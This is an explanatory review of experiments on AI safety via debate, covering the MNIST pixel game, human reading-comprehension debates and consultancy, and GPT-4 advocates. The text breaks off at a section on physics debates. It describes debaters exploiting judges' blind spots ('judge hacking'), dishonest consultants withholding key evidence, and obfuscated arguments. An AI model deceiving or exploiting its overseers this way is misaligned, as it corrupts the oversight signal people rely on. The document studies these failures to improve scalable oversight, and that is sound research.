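# Do judges reward truth in AI debate? The experimental evidence

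## How debate works and what it assumes about the judge

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot check themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The judge decides which side is right, and the debater on that side earns a reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that systems trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth, because a lie gives the opponent something to expose. Machine-learning researchers also use "debate" for a technique in which several models try to improve their answers by discussing a problem and voting on it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether there is a judge.

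The proposal responds to a weakness in how developers train AI assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one, this training produces models that merely sound truthful. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor check the work of a more capable AI system.

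Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a supervisor can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In the hardest tasks, the person cannot judge even a finished answer, because it contains a flaw too subtle to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong in a way the person cannot see, and so might a reply to that criticism. In debate, the AI systems keep replying to each other until they reach a point the person can judge.

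### The debate game

Two debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one debater's win is the other's loss), so neither gains by going easy on the other. Developers would train the debaters through self-play, in which copies of one model compete against each other, a method that has worked very well for Go programs. After training, the system can answer without holding a debate, so the judge's verdicts matter mainly as a training signal.

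"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, a problem the judge had not thought of. Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bali wins. The debaters follow one line of argument through a huge tree of possible arguments, without listing everything relevant to the choice. The judge treats the outcome of that line as evidence about the whole tree, assuming that a skilled debater with a better line would have taken it.

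All this depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If it holds, they expect players to be honest at the game's Nash equilibria, where neither player can gain by switching strategy alone. They describe the claim as empirical and say it may be true in some settings and false in others.

In their game, both debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Most experiments instead assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. The game's designers recommend this for tests, partly because human debaters may be honest out of habit, and partly because, if the honest side beats every liar, a debater trained to play optimally would end up honest.

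The theoretical case for debate is an analogy with computational complexity, the study of how much time or memory different problems require. The analogy replaces the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, *H* can decide the questions in the class P. With a single adviser who supplies a supporting statement *x*, it can decide any question *q* of the form "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts". These questions make up the class NP, problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. An opponent who answers with *y* changes the condition to "there is an *x* such that for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts", and each further turn adds another layer. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play lets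 *H* decide everything in PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many primes lie below an enormous number. She states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the halves is false too, and Bob names it. Alice must then split that half, and so on down to a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The judge only has to check Alice's addition and test that one number, and a false total will be caught as long as Bob names a false half each time.

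Irving and colleagues stress that these are only analogies. The theorem requires optimal debaters and a judge that makes no mistakes on its small final check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original framework also assumes an honest strategy able to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps.

### A judge that sees six pixels

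Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues ran their first experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network they had already trained to name a digit from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels. It got 59.4% of digits right from six pixels and 48.2% from four.

The debaters saw the full image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had six (or four). The debater whose digit the judge network scored higher won. Both debaters' moves were chosen by a search program, Monte Carlo tree search, with no training. It explored 10,000 continuations before each move with full access to the judge, which gave a fair approximation of best play. For every image, the liar tried all nine wrong digits and was credited with a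 win if any of them won.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side wins, liar free to switch digits | Honest side wins, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The usually cited increase in the judge's accuracy, from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% with debate, combines the effect of debate with the effect of making the liar commit to a digit in advance. When the liar commits, the judge compares only the two claimed digits. When the liar may switch, the judge picks from all ten, as it does with random pixels, and any wrong guess counts as a win for the liar. Debate without commitment is therefore a closer match to the random-pixel test, and it improves accuracy by 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four.

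OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account of the same work, gives an intuition for the gain. An image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. In one sample game, the image is a 5. The liar claims it is a 6 and reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which the two digits share. The honest debater then reveals pixels at the upper right, where most 6s have no ink.

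When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were scattered, but in debate they clustered on false claims of 8 and 9, with a 5 passed off as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The paper suggests the rules may be to blame, since debaters could reveal only inked pixels and the honest side could never show a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Whatever the cause, the search program found and exploited this judge's weakness. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls this kind of failure judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right.

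The judge was a network that turned pixels into scores, with no stake in the outcome and no opinion to protect. The researchers fixed it before the games began. They chose not to train it alongside the debaters because that would have required knowing the right answers during the game, and debate is meant to work without them. The debaters also could not present false evidence, since they could only reveal real pixels. The experiment therefore tests whether competition brings out evidence that favours the truth when the judge's output is always its best estimate from that evidence. It does not test how a person would behave in the judge's place.

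"AI safety via debate" also describes an informal experiment with people, using a website where two players argue over whether a photograph hidden from the judge shows a cat or a dog. The players can say anything, true or false, but each may reveal only one real pixel. In one example, Alice says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob says it is a blade of grass, and then has to explain why there is no green just above or below it. The paper reports that the honest player usually won, but gives no counts.

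### Sincere judges and reliable judges

A human judge can be insincere or unreliable. An insincere judge does not try to pick the true side, or reports a verdict other than the one they reached. An unreliable judge tries to pick the true side but gets it wrong. Debate needs a judge who is both sincere and reliable. Under the honest-judge assumption, the judge decides sincerely, and their decisions favour the true side when both debaters argue well.

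Experimenters can do a lot to encourage judges to report their beliefs sincerely. Michael and colleagues asked their judges for a probability and scored them with the formula log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. Before the deduction for extra rounds, a judge who gave the correct answer 90% scores about −0.15, compared with −1 for 50% and about −3.3 for 10%. Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting exactly what they believe, but rewarding accuracy cannot ensure that their beliefs are true.

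*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) lists reasons why a well-meaning judge may still give wrong answers, including bias, missing expertise and limited capacity to work through a problem. Debate could correct these failings. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once somebody points out the bias might still reach unbiased verdicts, and a judge who can check facts but does not know where to look can follow an honest debater's directions. But debate could also make judgments worse. If a judge enjoys hearing a prejudice confirmed, a debater's best strategy is to confirm it. Irving and Askell's intuition is that debate improves the judgments of people above some threshold of ability and worsens those of people below it. They do not say where the threshold lies.

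Irving and colleagues had raised several worries a year earlier. People are prone to belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. Because a debate follows only one line of argument, an honest rebuttal may rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. The material may also be far beyond the judge's understanding. Suppose debaters narrow a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long to one inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who has never met these terms can perhaps still see whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about that, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical and is not. A judge might also follow every few statements of a long debate without understanding the whole. Many real questions require weighing several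 pieces of weak evidence together, and a debate about a single line of argument is poorly suited to that. Later work added the obfuscated argument, a long argument with a flaw somewhere that neither the opponent nor the judge can locate.

OpenAI conceded at the time that humans "might simply be poor judges", even of the simplest facts left in dispute. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a 2023 talk on the research programme at New York University and Anthropic, Bowman asked whether judges have blind spots that no amount of training removes, and said there was little good evidence either way. Such blind spots are systematic errors, which a debater can learn to exploit, unlike random mistakes. The question remains open in recent plans for using debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out how a developer could argue that a system trained through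 debate is safe, and the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the paper lists "good human input" among the things the argument still needs.

### Four claims to test

"Judges favour the truth" is too loose a statement to test in one experiment. It breaks down into four claims:

1. Debate makes the judge more accurate than the judge would be otherwise.
2. A debater defending the truth wins more often than an equally able debater defending a falsehood.
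3. This advantage holds or grows as debaters become more skilled.
4. The advantage survives when developers train the debaters against the judge.

Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others. For example, a judge might answer 80% of two-option questions correctly alone but only 75% after debates. Honesty is the better strategy for a debater here because the honest side wins three debates in four, even though the debates made the judge less accurate. On a set of misleading questions, debates might raise a judge's accuracy from 30% to 45%. The judge has improved, but lying is still the better strategy because the dishonest side wins more than half the debates.

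For a developer who wants to train honest systems, the truthful debater's advantage matters more than the judge's improvement. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the field has relied on the wrong number for this reason. Instead of judge accuracy they propose the agent score difference,

log *p*(true) − log *p*(false),

where *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives to the AI system's answer when the system argues for the truth, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives to its answer when it argues for the falsehood. If the judge believes an honest system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A system that wants the judge's agreement then has a mild reason to be honest. In a debate where identical debaters write their turns simultaneously, the measure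 carries the same information as judge accuracy, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater is telling the truth. With a lone adviser the two numbers separate, since the judge can be credulous towards honest and dishonest advisers alike.

To test whether the truthful side keeps its advantage as debaters improve, researchers need a measure of skill that does not depend on being right. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) define a debater's persuasiveness as how often judges pick its side, averaged over arguing the correct answer and arguing the incorrect one. They convert win rates into Elo ratings, the skill scores used in chess, and rate each model separately for each side. The gap between the two ratings is the truthful side's advantage, and they check whether it widens or narrows as overall persuasiveness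 rises.

The claim about training went untested the longest, although the theory is about trained debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point out that the theoretical guarantees apply only to debaters trained to convergence on the judge's signal. Most experiments instead tell an existing model which side to take. Some add best-of-*N* sampling, in which the model writes *N* arguments and a scorer keeps the most persuasive, as an easier substitute for training. Kenton and colleagues also note that developers had already trained these models to be honest. The debater assigned the false answer may therefore argue less well than a system without such training, which may make debate look more effective than it is. Researchers have since begun to train debaters directly against judges, including in *Debate Training Reduces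 Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

### What the experiments compare

Researchers need to know the right answers to score a judge's verdicts, and nobody knows them for questions beyond every human expert. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggested a way around this that became known as sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get correct answers from the model without expert help, and experts then mark the results. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, simplified the design by using questions with known answers in place of the experts. In their trial, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points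 higher than they did without it. Debate experiments follow the same pattern, in which a weak judge hears stronger debaters and researchers score the verdict against a known answer.

The debaters also need a real advantage over the judge. Experiments usually create it with the hidden-passage design, in which the debaters read a text that the judge sees only through quotations. The text corresponds to the full image in the digit game, and the quotations to the pixels. Michael and colleagues let each debater quote up to 250 characters per turn, and software marked every genuine quotation so that the judge could trust it. On average, a round could reveal at most 1.8% of a story. Some earlier experiments gave judges a few minutes with the text instead of hiding it entirely. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists this difference among the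 possible reasons for those experiments' less favourable results.

The texts nearly always come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Pang, Parrish and colleagues paid writers to read each piece in full and write questions that a skimming reader would miss, then tested the questions on people who had 45 seconds per question. About half the questions went into a hard subset, which most of the hurried readers got wrong even though readers with unlimited time had agreed on a clear answer. New readers with the full text scored 93.5% overall and 89.1% on the hard subset. Debate experiments generally keep two of the four options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, so guessing earns 50%. Many use only the science-fiction stories, where background knowledge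 does not help. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges started with between 45% and 55% confidence in each option 91% of the time.

This design gives the debaters an advantage over the judge in knowledge. Irving and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that the debater who "knows more" stands in for one who "thinks better". Kenton and colleagues object that future systems will differ from people in reasoning, mathematics and much else, so experiments should include those gaps too. Hidden passages also limit how long a debate can usefully run. Bowman observes that debaters who keep quoting will eventually have read the judge the whole story, after which the judge no longer needs the debate.

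The simplest way to evaluate debate is to compare it with the unaided baseline, the accuracy of the same judge answering without a debater or adviser. When the passage is hidden, the judge is guessing about a story it has never seen, so almost any protocol that gives it a few genuine quotations will beat this baseline. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call this the weak baseline problem. Researchers therefore often also report a ceiling, the score of a judge that has the text.

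Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a fairer baseline for debate. A single consultant argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may ask questions. The consultant gets twice a debater's word limit, so the judge sees as much argument and quotation per round as in a debate. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which a rater faces one expert who has no reason to be truthful and nobody to contradict it. But a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%, however much the consultant knows. If debate beats consultancy, that may show little more than that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear only the wrong side half the time.

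Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the adviser choose which answer to argue for. Roger argued that ordinary consultancy beats guessing on a question only if the best case for the right answer is more convincing than the best case for the wrong one. In that case, an adviser trained to convince will choose the right answer, and the judge can accept it. Roger concluded that open consultancy is the stronger baseline and that debate should have to beat it. Commenters on the post disagreed. One argued that there is no reason to expect the truth to be more convincing without an opponent, because a judge who hears only one side may find a proof that √3 is rational just as plausible as a proof that it is irrational. Another thought open consultancy should be compared with debate in which the debaters also choose their answers.

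Open consultancy has a further problem as a test, because current models usually know the answer and say so. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the adviser chose the correct option on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe an extreme case, an imaginary protocol named OpenTrust in which the judge believes whatever the system chooses to say. OpenTrust would score very well with today's models even though it involves no oversight.

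The choice of baseline can determine whether debate appears to help. Suppose a judge working alone is right on 80% of questions, and that with an adviser present the judge adopts the adviser's answer on a random half of them. Under consultancy, where the adviser is right half the time, accuracy falls to 65%. Under open consultancy with an adviser who is right 90% of the time, it rises to 85%. If debate has no effect and the judge stays at 80%, it would still appear to raise accuracy by 15 points compared with consultancy. It would show no effect compared with the unaided judge, and a 5-point loss compared with open consultancy.

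Published results are just as sensitive to the choice of comparison. In the study by Khan and colleagues, human judges working with hidden passages scored 60% unaided, 78% with a consultant and 88% with debate. Debate improved accuracy by 28 points over the unaided judge and by 10 over consultancy, but the larger figure includes the value of hearing anything about a story the judge hasn't read. When nothing is hidden, consultancy can even be a handicap. In a small trial on 100 grade-school mathematics questions, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that consultancy gave the AI system less incentive to be truthful than simply rewarding it for agreeing with what the judge already thought. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but they did not consider this strong evidence for debate. In their view, that would require a clear win over the unaided judge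 and, on hidden passages, a score as good as that of a judge who had read the text, and they found neither.

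## Human debaters and human judges on reading-comprehension questions

In 2022 and 2023, a group at New York University reported three experiments with human debaters and judges, all using two-option questions from the QuALITY dataset. Language models of the time could not argue well about long texts, so using human debaters was a fairer test of the format. Debate did not make judges more accurate in the two 2022 experiments. It did in the 2023 experiment, but the researchers had changed both the debate and what they compared it with.

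### One argument for each answer

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories in full. For each question, a writer argued for one assigned answer in at most 500 characters and picked up to three supporting snippets from the story. The writers did not know which answer was correct. Each time a judge chose their answer, they earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong. The bonus was larger for wrong answers because they are harder to defend. Neither side saw the other's argument.

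The judges were 194 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a reading test. They had 90 seconds with each question's materials. In one condition they could open only the full story, in a second they also saw the snippets from both sides, and in a third they had the story, the snippets and the arguments. Clicking on a snippet took the judge to that place in the story. Three people judged each question in each condition, and nobody judged the same question in more than one condition.

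The wrong answers had qualified for the experiment in one of two ways. Either most hurried readers had fallen for them in earlier tests, or most readers with unlimited time had named them the best wrong option. About half met both criteria. The study breaks accuracy down accordingly:

| Who had found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
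| Both groups of readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and adding the arguments reduced that gain by 1.6 to 4.6 points. Parrish and colleagues concluded only that the arguments had no clear effect, and they did not report a significance test for the difference.

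Judges who said they read the snippets did better than those who did not, but judges who said they read the arguments did no better than those who ignored them. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had ignored them, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Judges also favoured longer arguments, although arguments for right and wrong answers were equally long on average. Every ten extra words in an argument raised the chance that a judge would choose its answer by about 1.2 percentage points.

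A longer time limit probably would not have made the arguments more useful to judges. In pilot rounds, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave nearly the same accuracy, and in the main experiment the median judge who had arguments to read finished in 57 seconds. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments didn't help because there was no rebuttal, which left judges to spot misleading arguments on their own.

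Bowman (2022), in *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, called the finding a very slight reason to think debate is hard to use in practice. Bowman thought that a single exchange would need an extremely careful judge, and that longer debates would require less care, especially if the judge could influence them. Paul Christiano replied that multi-turn debates could probably handle these questions, and that if they couldn't, that would reveal something significant about debate or human reasoning. Beth Barnes, who had worked with Christiano on earlier human debates, reported a different problem from their debates about a short story: people often sense that a text implies something without knowing which words gave them that impression, which leaves an honest debater unable to justify a correct reading. Barnes guessed that the New York experiment went wrong because its debates were too shallow,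 not because of this problem.

### Adding a rebuttal

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues kept the original arguments and hired new writers to rebut them. Each writer read the story and the arguments and snippets for both answers, then wrote a counterargument to one of the arguments and could add more snippets.

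The researchers also recruited more careful judges. They hired 32 freelancers from 144 applicants, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers, and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. Judges had five minutes for each judgment instead of 90 seconds. They answered once after the opening arguments and again after the counterarguments. In a comparison condition, they had only the story and the snippets.

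Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose midpoint meant abstaining. At first the payments made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure. Judges abstained less than the researchers had expected, and a survey after the pilot suggested why. Several said they disliked appearing indecisive, or thought their job was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. Debate requires judges to report their beliefs sincerely, and these judges were not doing so, though they had no wish to deceive. The researchers raised the threshold to 75% and told judges that knowing when to abstain was a key part of the task. Abstentions rose from about 7% to about 20%.

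The final judgments, made after the counterarguments, came out as follows:

| Abstaining pays below | Judge sees | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% confidence | Story and snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% confidence | Story, snippets, arguments and counterarguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% confidence | Story and snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% confidence | Story, snippets, arguments and counterarguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

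Excluding abstentions, neither the arguments nor the counterarguments nor the payment rule had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Under the lower threshold, judges who read the arguments were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right. These differences nearly disappeared under the higher threshold.

Poor writing does not seem to explain the result. The researchers rated every argument for four of the stories, and each type of argument averaged above 7 out of 10. Of the counterarguments, 90% of those for the correct answer and 85% of those for the incorrect answer engaged with the argument they opposed. Parrish and colleagues pointed instead to the questions. Some had a plain factual answer, and writers defending the false one had to lie or take facts out of context. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and a writer could make a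 respectable case for either option. The researchers suspected that these interpretive questions made debate especially difficult, but they did not compare judges' accuracy on the two types of question.

### Trained debaters and a hidden story

For the 2023 experiment, Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people to serve as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. The researchers used questions from QuALITY's hard subset, dropped any that a reader could answer from a sentence or two, and hid the story from the judges.

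Each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, and then they took turns. After each round the judge stated a probability for each answer, asked questions or made demands, and decided whether to accept the small penalty for another round. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the software held back each statement until both were ready. Everyone learned the right answer at the end of a debate, and the group met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong.

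The team compared debate with consultancy, and ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human advocates. All the judges were human.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Newly quoted characters per round | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
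| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |
| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Judges were 10 points more accurate in debate than in consultancy when the advocates were human (p = 0.04). For samples of this size, a 95% confidence interval on the gap runs from about zero to 21 points, so the data are compatible with a large benefit or almost none. Some of the questions were flawed or arguable. Michael and colleagues used debaters' ratings to estimate that even a judge who knew the story would score only about 92.5%, which is 8.5 points higher than judges scored in debate.

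Honesty was also a larger advantage in debate than in consultancy. Human consultants defending a false answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, while debaters defending one won only 16% of their debates.

The debate and consultancy conditions were not perfectly matched. Debates began in February, but the researchers introduced consultancy only in June, and the pool of participants changed in between. The gap remained barely significant (p = 0.049) in a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual judges, but the model could not remove the effect of practice. By the time the regular feedback sessions began, participants were experienced at judging human debates but still learning how to question a consultant. Part of the 10-point gap may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with consultancy.

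Debates had 68% as many rounds as consultancies. Debaters wrote more per round, however, so going by the averages, the judge had only about a tenth less text to read. The difference in quoted evidence was larger, with debates revealing an average of 3.5% of the story and consultancies 5.8%.

Calibration error measures the average gap between how confident judges were and how often they were right. It was lowest in human debates, but judges there were still overconfident when nearly certain, and the verdicts they gave with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in debates and overconfident in consultancies. Judges of human consultancies scored −1.24 on average, worse than the −1 they would have received for giving even odds and stopping immediately.

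Accuracy varied widely among judges. The two best made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them, which means the others were right about 80% of the time.

### Where the judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues examined every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, often more than one per case. There were few such cases, about 24 debates and 25 consultancies.

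The most common problem in consultancies, present in 52% of the failures, was that the judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. One question asked why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story "The Cool War", sells small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats. The consultant was assigned to argue that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans, and kept citing Pashkov's remark to the Cubans that he favours any disturbance near the United States. When the judge asked what evidence there might be for the other answer, the consultant mentioned that the police later arrest the Cubans and said that answer was tough to argue for, but left out the passage in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. After eleven rounds, the judge put 60% on the wrong answer.

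When two people debated the same question, the honest debater quoted the passage about the invoice and pointed out that it comes after the arms sale. After three rounds, the judge was 99% sure of the right answer. These transcripts show how debate can help, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so they aren't evidence of how often it does.

In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater overlooked or held back important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater made. A quarter ended after a single round, before either side could answer the other, and another 8% ended immediately after the judge switched sides. Michael and colleagues argue that most of these failures are avoidable, for instance by making judges wait one more round after changing their minds.

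The researchers also expect honest debaters to overlook less evidence as they become more skilled, whereas more skilled consultants should be better at hiding it. They acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too. In 29% of the failed debates, the dishonest side won by appealing to a false intuition the judge held. Either side could lose a debate through a lapse of attention, but a debater who learns which intuitions mislead people can exploit them repeatedly. The study was too small to show whether the same intuitions recurred.

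### GPT-4 as the advocate

Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 argued. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, and neither figure differed significantly from the results with human advocates. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much of the story per round as human debaters did. In its debates, 35% of the text it quoted was repeated, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges rated its engagement with the opponent's points at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for human debaters. In its debate on "The Cool War", both copies of the model quoted Pashkov's remark about disturbances turn after turn, while the judge stayed at even odds.

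GPT-4 was also unconvincing as a dishonest consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Judges learned to expose its lies by, for example, asking for a summary of the whole story, which sometimes revealed the correct answer. An honest GPT-4 consultant had no lie to expose, so judges remained somewhat unsure. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may partly explain this weakness at arguing for wrong answers.

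They also conclude that debate becomes more useful as advocates improve. When skilled humans replaced weak AI advocates, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. But neither change was statistically significant, and people differ from GPT-4 in much more than debating skill, so this is weak evidence for a trend. Khan and colleagues later tested it more directly by varying the persuasiveness of model debaters.

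### Why the results changed

The 2023 experiment differed from its predecessors in nearly every respect.

| | Single-turn (2022) | Two-turn (2022) | Michael and colleagues (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | Full text for 90 seconds | Full text for up to five minutes | Quotations only |
| Exchange | One argument per side | One argument and one rebuttal per side | As many rounds as the judge wants |
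| Questions from the judge | None | None | After every round |
| Advocates | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive debaters |
| Judges | 194 crowd workers | 16 selected freelancers | Drawn from the same 19 people as the debaters |
| Feedback to judges | Result after each answer | Bonus shown after each question | Correct answer, plus group reviews |
| Compared with | Story and snippets, no arguments | Story and snippets, no arguments | One consultant, wrong half the time |

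Michael and colleagues offer three explanations. Their debates had no fixed end, so debaters always had to expect that their opponent would get another chance to expose a lie. Judges could ask for what they needed. Judges also could not skim the story, so they had to rely on the debate. The experiment changed all three at once, so it cannot show which mattered.

The earlier studies make some simpler explanations less likely. The two-turn study used better judges, gave them more time and added a rebuttal, yet the arguments still did not help. Judges had also received feedback before 2023. The single-turn study told them after every answer whether they were right, and their accuracy rose by about four points with practice whether or not they saw arguments, so they were getting used to the task rather than learning to use the arguments.

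There is less evidence about questions from the judge. Michael and colleagues piloted debates in which the judge stayed silent, and found that these confused both debaters and judges and often ended too early, but they did not report accuracy. A quarter of the failed debates ended after one round, but this doesn't show that longer debates are safer, because judges may also have stopped early in many debates they got right. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later tested trained model debaters and a model judge, with the story hidden from the judge, and found the judge equally accurate after one turn and after two.

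The hidden story is therefore the most plausible of the three explanations, though none of these studies tested it on its own. A judge who can search the text needs advocates less and may do better by ignoring them. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk, Julian Michael described the human result as evidence for using debate on hard tasks once models argue well enough. Michael added that the result came from a single domain, and that Google DeepMind's tests on questions with no hidden text had not produced positive results. Those later tests are consistent with the hidden-story explanation.

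A fourth possible explanation, the change in comparison condition, may matter as much as the other three. The 2022 study compared debate with giving a reader the story and well-chosen snippets from both sides, while the 2023 study compared it with consultancy. Both findings could be true, because arguments might add nothing to good quotations from both sides even if debate works better than a lone consultant who may be hiding half the evidence.

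### Quotations or exposed lies

One objection to the 2023 result is that the debaters may have helped judges mainly by finding relevant passages in the story. An opponent exposes lies, but also quotes passages that a dishonest consultant would leave out, and in the single-turn study only the snippets had helped judges.

Michael and colleagues reply that consultants quoted more than debaters did, both per round and in total, yet their judges did worse. They suggest that a judge has little reason to trust a consultant's unsupported claims, so consultants have to rely on quotations. In a debate, a claim gains credibility when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it, even without a supporting quotation.

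The reply shows that the amount of quotation does not explain the result, but it leaves open whether the choice of quotations does. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and still omit the one passage that matters, as the consultant on "The Cool War" did. The researchers' own error analysis found missing evidence in about half of the failed consultancies. An opponent would have helped just by quoting the missing passage.

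Some evidence suggests that exposing lies also mattered. Judges had no instructions to punish liars, but they usually turned sharply against a debater caught in an obvious lie. This sometimes hurt the honest debater. In 8% of the failed debates, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it.

The 2023 study tested neither quotations from both sides without arguments nor arguments from both sides without rebuttals, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Tests with model judges give the objection some support. Khan and colleagues found that model judges were more accurate with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. The self-play study found that most of the gap between consultancy and debate closed under "double consultancy", in which the judge hears a separate consultant for each answer and neither responds to the other.

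Double consultancy did not close the whole gap with debate. When each side speaks only once, the two formats look identical to the judge, and before the models were trained, the judge was equally accurate with both. After training, the judge was more accurate with models trained to debate than with models trained as consultants, even though neither kind could rebut the other side. For these models, at least, part of the benefit of having an opponent came from what they had learned to write by competing.

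## Human debates on physics and mathematics problems

In the reading-comprehension experiments, the debaters knew a story better than the judge did. In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI worked on a harder case, in which the judge could see all the information but did not understand the subject. In these exploratory sessions, the researchers rewrote the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win. They published no controlled accuracy figures, so the sessions show how debates can fail but not how often. Two political scientists had earlier obtained controlled figures in experiments on mathematics problems, which they ran to study expert testimony in court.

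### Debates about physics

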